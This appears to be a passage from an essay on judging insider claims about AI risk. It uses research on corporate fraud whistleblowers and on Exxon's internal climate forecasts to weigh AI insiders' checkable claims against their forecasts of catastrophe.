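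### How often the accusers are right

Dyck and colleagues can't say what share of accusations are true, because they began with cases that already looked like fraud and asked who had exposed them. An employee who accused an honest company would rarely appear in their sample, yet the share of true accusations depends heavily on how common such false accusations are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud and that, borrowing the study's 17%, employees accuse 17 of those 100. If employees also accuse 1% of the 900 honest companies, there are 9 false accusations, and 17 of the 26 accusations (65%) are true. If they accuse 5% of the honest companies, there are 45 false accusations, and only 17 of 62 (27%) are true.

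A study that begins with the accusations avoids this problem. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, collected employees' complaints to a federal agency and allegations in the press, then followed the accused companies. These companies were more likely to correct their published accounts later and to face shareholder lawsuits, and they tended to perform worse. This suggests that many of the accusers had noticed something real. But an accusation can itself cause a lawsuit, and companies also do badly for reasons unrelated to fraud, so these results don't measure how many complaints were true.

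The number of complaints is a poor measure of how badly a company behaves. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used records from a firm that runs reporting hotlines for other companies. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. Staff probably report more when they expect managers to listen, and managers who hear about a problem early can fix it. An AI developer with many internal complaints may therefore be safer than one with few.

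### Facts and forecasts

Investigators can look for records of fraud because it has already happened. Some AI insiders have made claims that can be checked in the same way. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo said he would lose his equity if he left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement, and documents that Vox published confirmed the threat. The research on fraud is a reasonable guide to such claims, and it suggests taking them seriously even when the accuser has a grievance.

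Insider evidence is much less useful for checking Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. No invoice or email could confirm that figure today. Humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't refute it either, because he thinks survival is more likely than not.

Exxon's scientists forecast global warming, and enough time has passed to check their forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five journal articles from 1977 to 2003. Depending on the test, between 63% and 83% of them were consistent with the warming that followed. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in projections by academic and government scientists.

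Exxon's record shows that a company's own scientists can forecast a harm well while its advertisements cast doubt on it. But Exxon's scientists used physical models like those of outside scientists and got similar results. AI insiders have no comparable model for the chance of losing control of AI, and outside experts disagree widely about it. The Exxon record offers more support for AI insiders' forecasts of how fast AI will improve, since they can measure past progress and extrapolate. Anthropic's founders were right to bet that larger models would keep getting better, but that doesn't make them right about a catastrophe, because predicting one requires judging what people and machines will do in a situation nobody has seen.

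The tobacco and oil cases also make worried insiders look too reliable, because the cases became famous only after the harm proved real. If a company's engineers privately feared a disaster that never came, nobody would sue and historians would have little reason to look for their memos, so the number of such memos is unknown.

### A gap in the other direction

Exxon acknowledged more danger in its private papers than in its advertorials. AI developers already warn publicly that their technology is dangerous, so outsiders can't simply look for a hidden fear. Under Supran and Oreskes' categories, Dario Amodei's public essays and his private 2022 memo would be classified the same way, since he acknowledges in both that AI is dangerous. Researchers would need finer categories, based on how likely the writer thinks a catastrophe is, how soon it might come and whether the company's safeguards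 would prevent it.

If AI companies' public warnings were mainly advertising, their executives would be calmer in private than in public, but Amodei's memo is evidence against that. Exxon had the opposite gap, with more concern about warming in its private papers than in its public statements. At an AI company, a gap like Exxon's is more likely to concern safeguards, because the company gains from persuading customers and regulators that they work. The closest equivalent to Exxon's papers would be an internal memo admitting that the safeguards don't work.

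A fair comparison would also need private and public statements from the same months, because an AI researcher's opinion of a safety method can change with the next model. Exxon's internal papers were often a decade older than its advertorials, but climate science changed slowly enough for the comparison to remain useful. The private documents from AI developers would have to include routine ones, not just those that lawyers and leakers chose.
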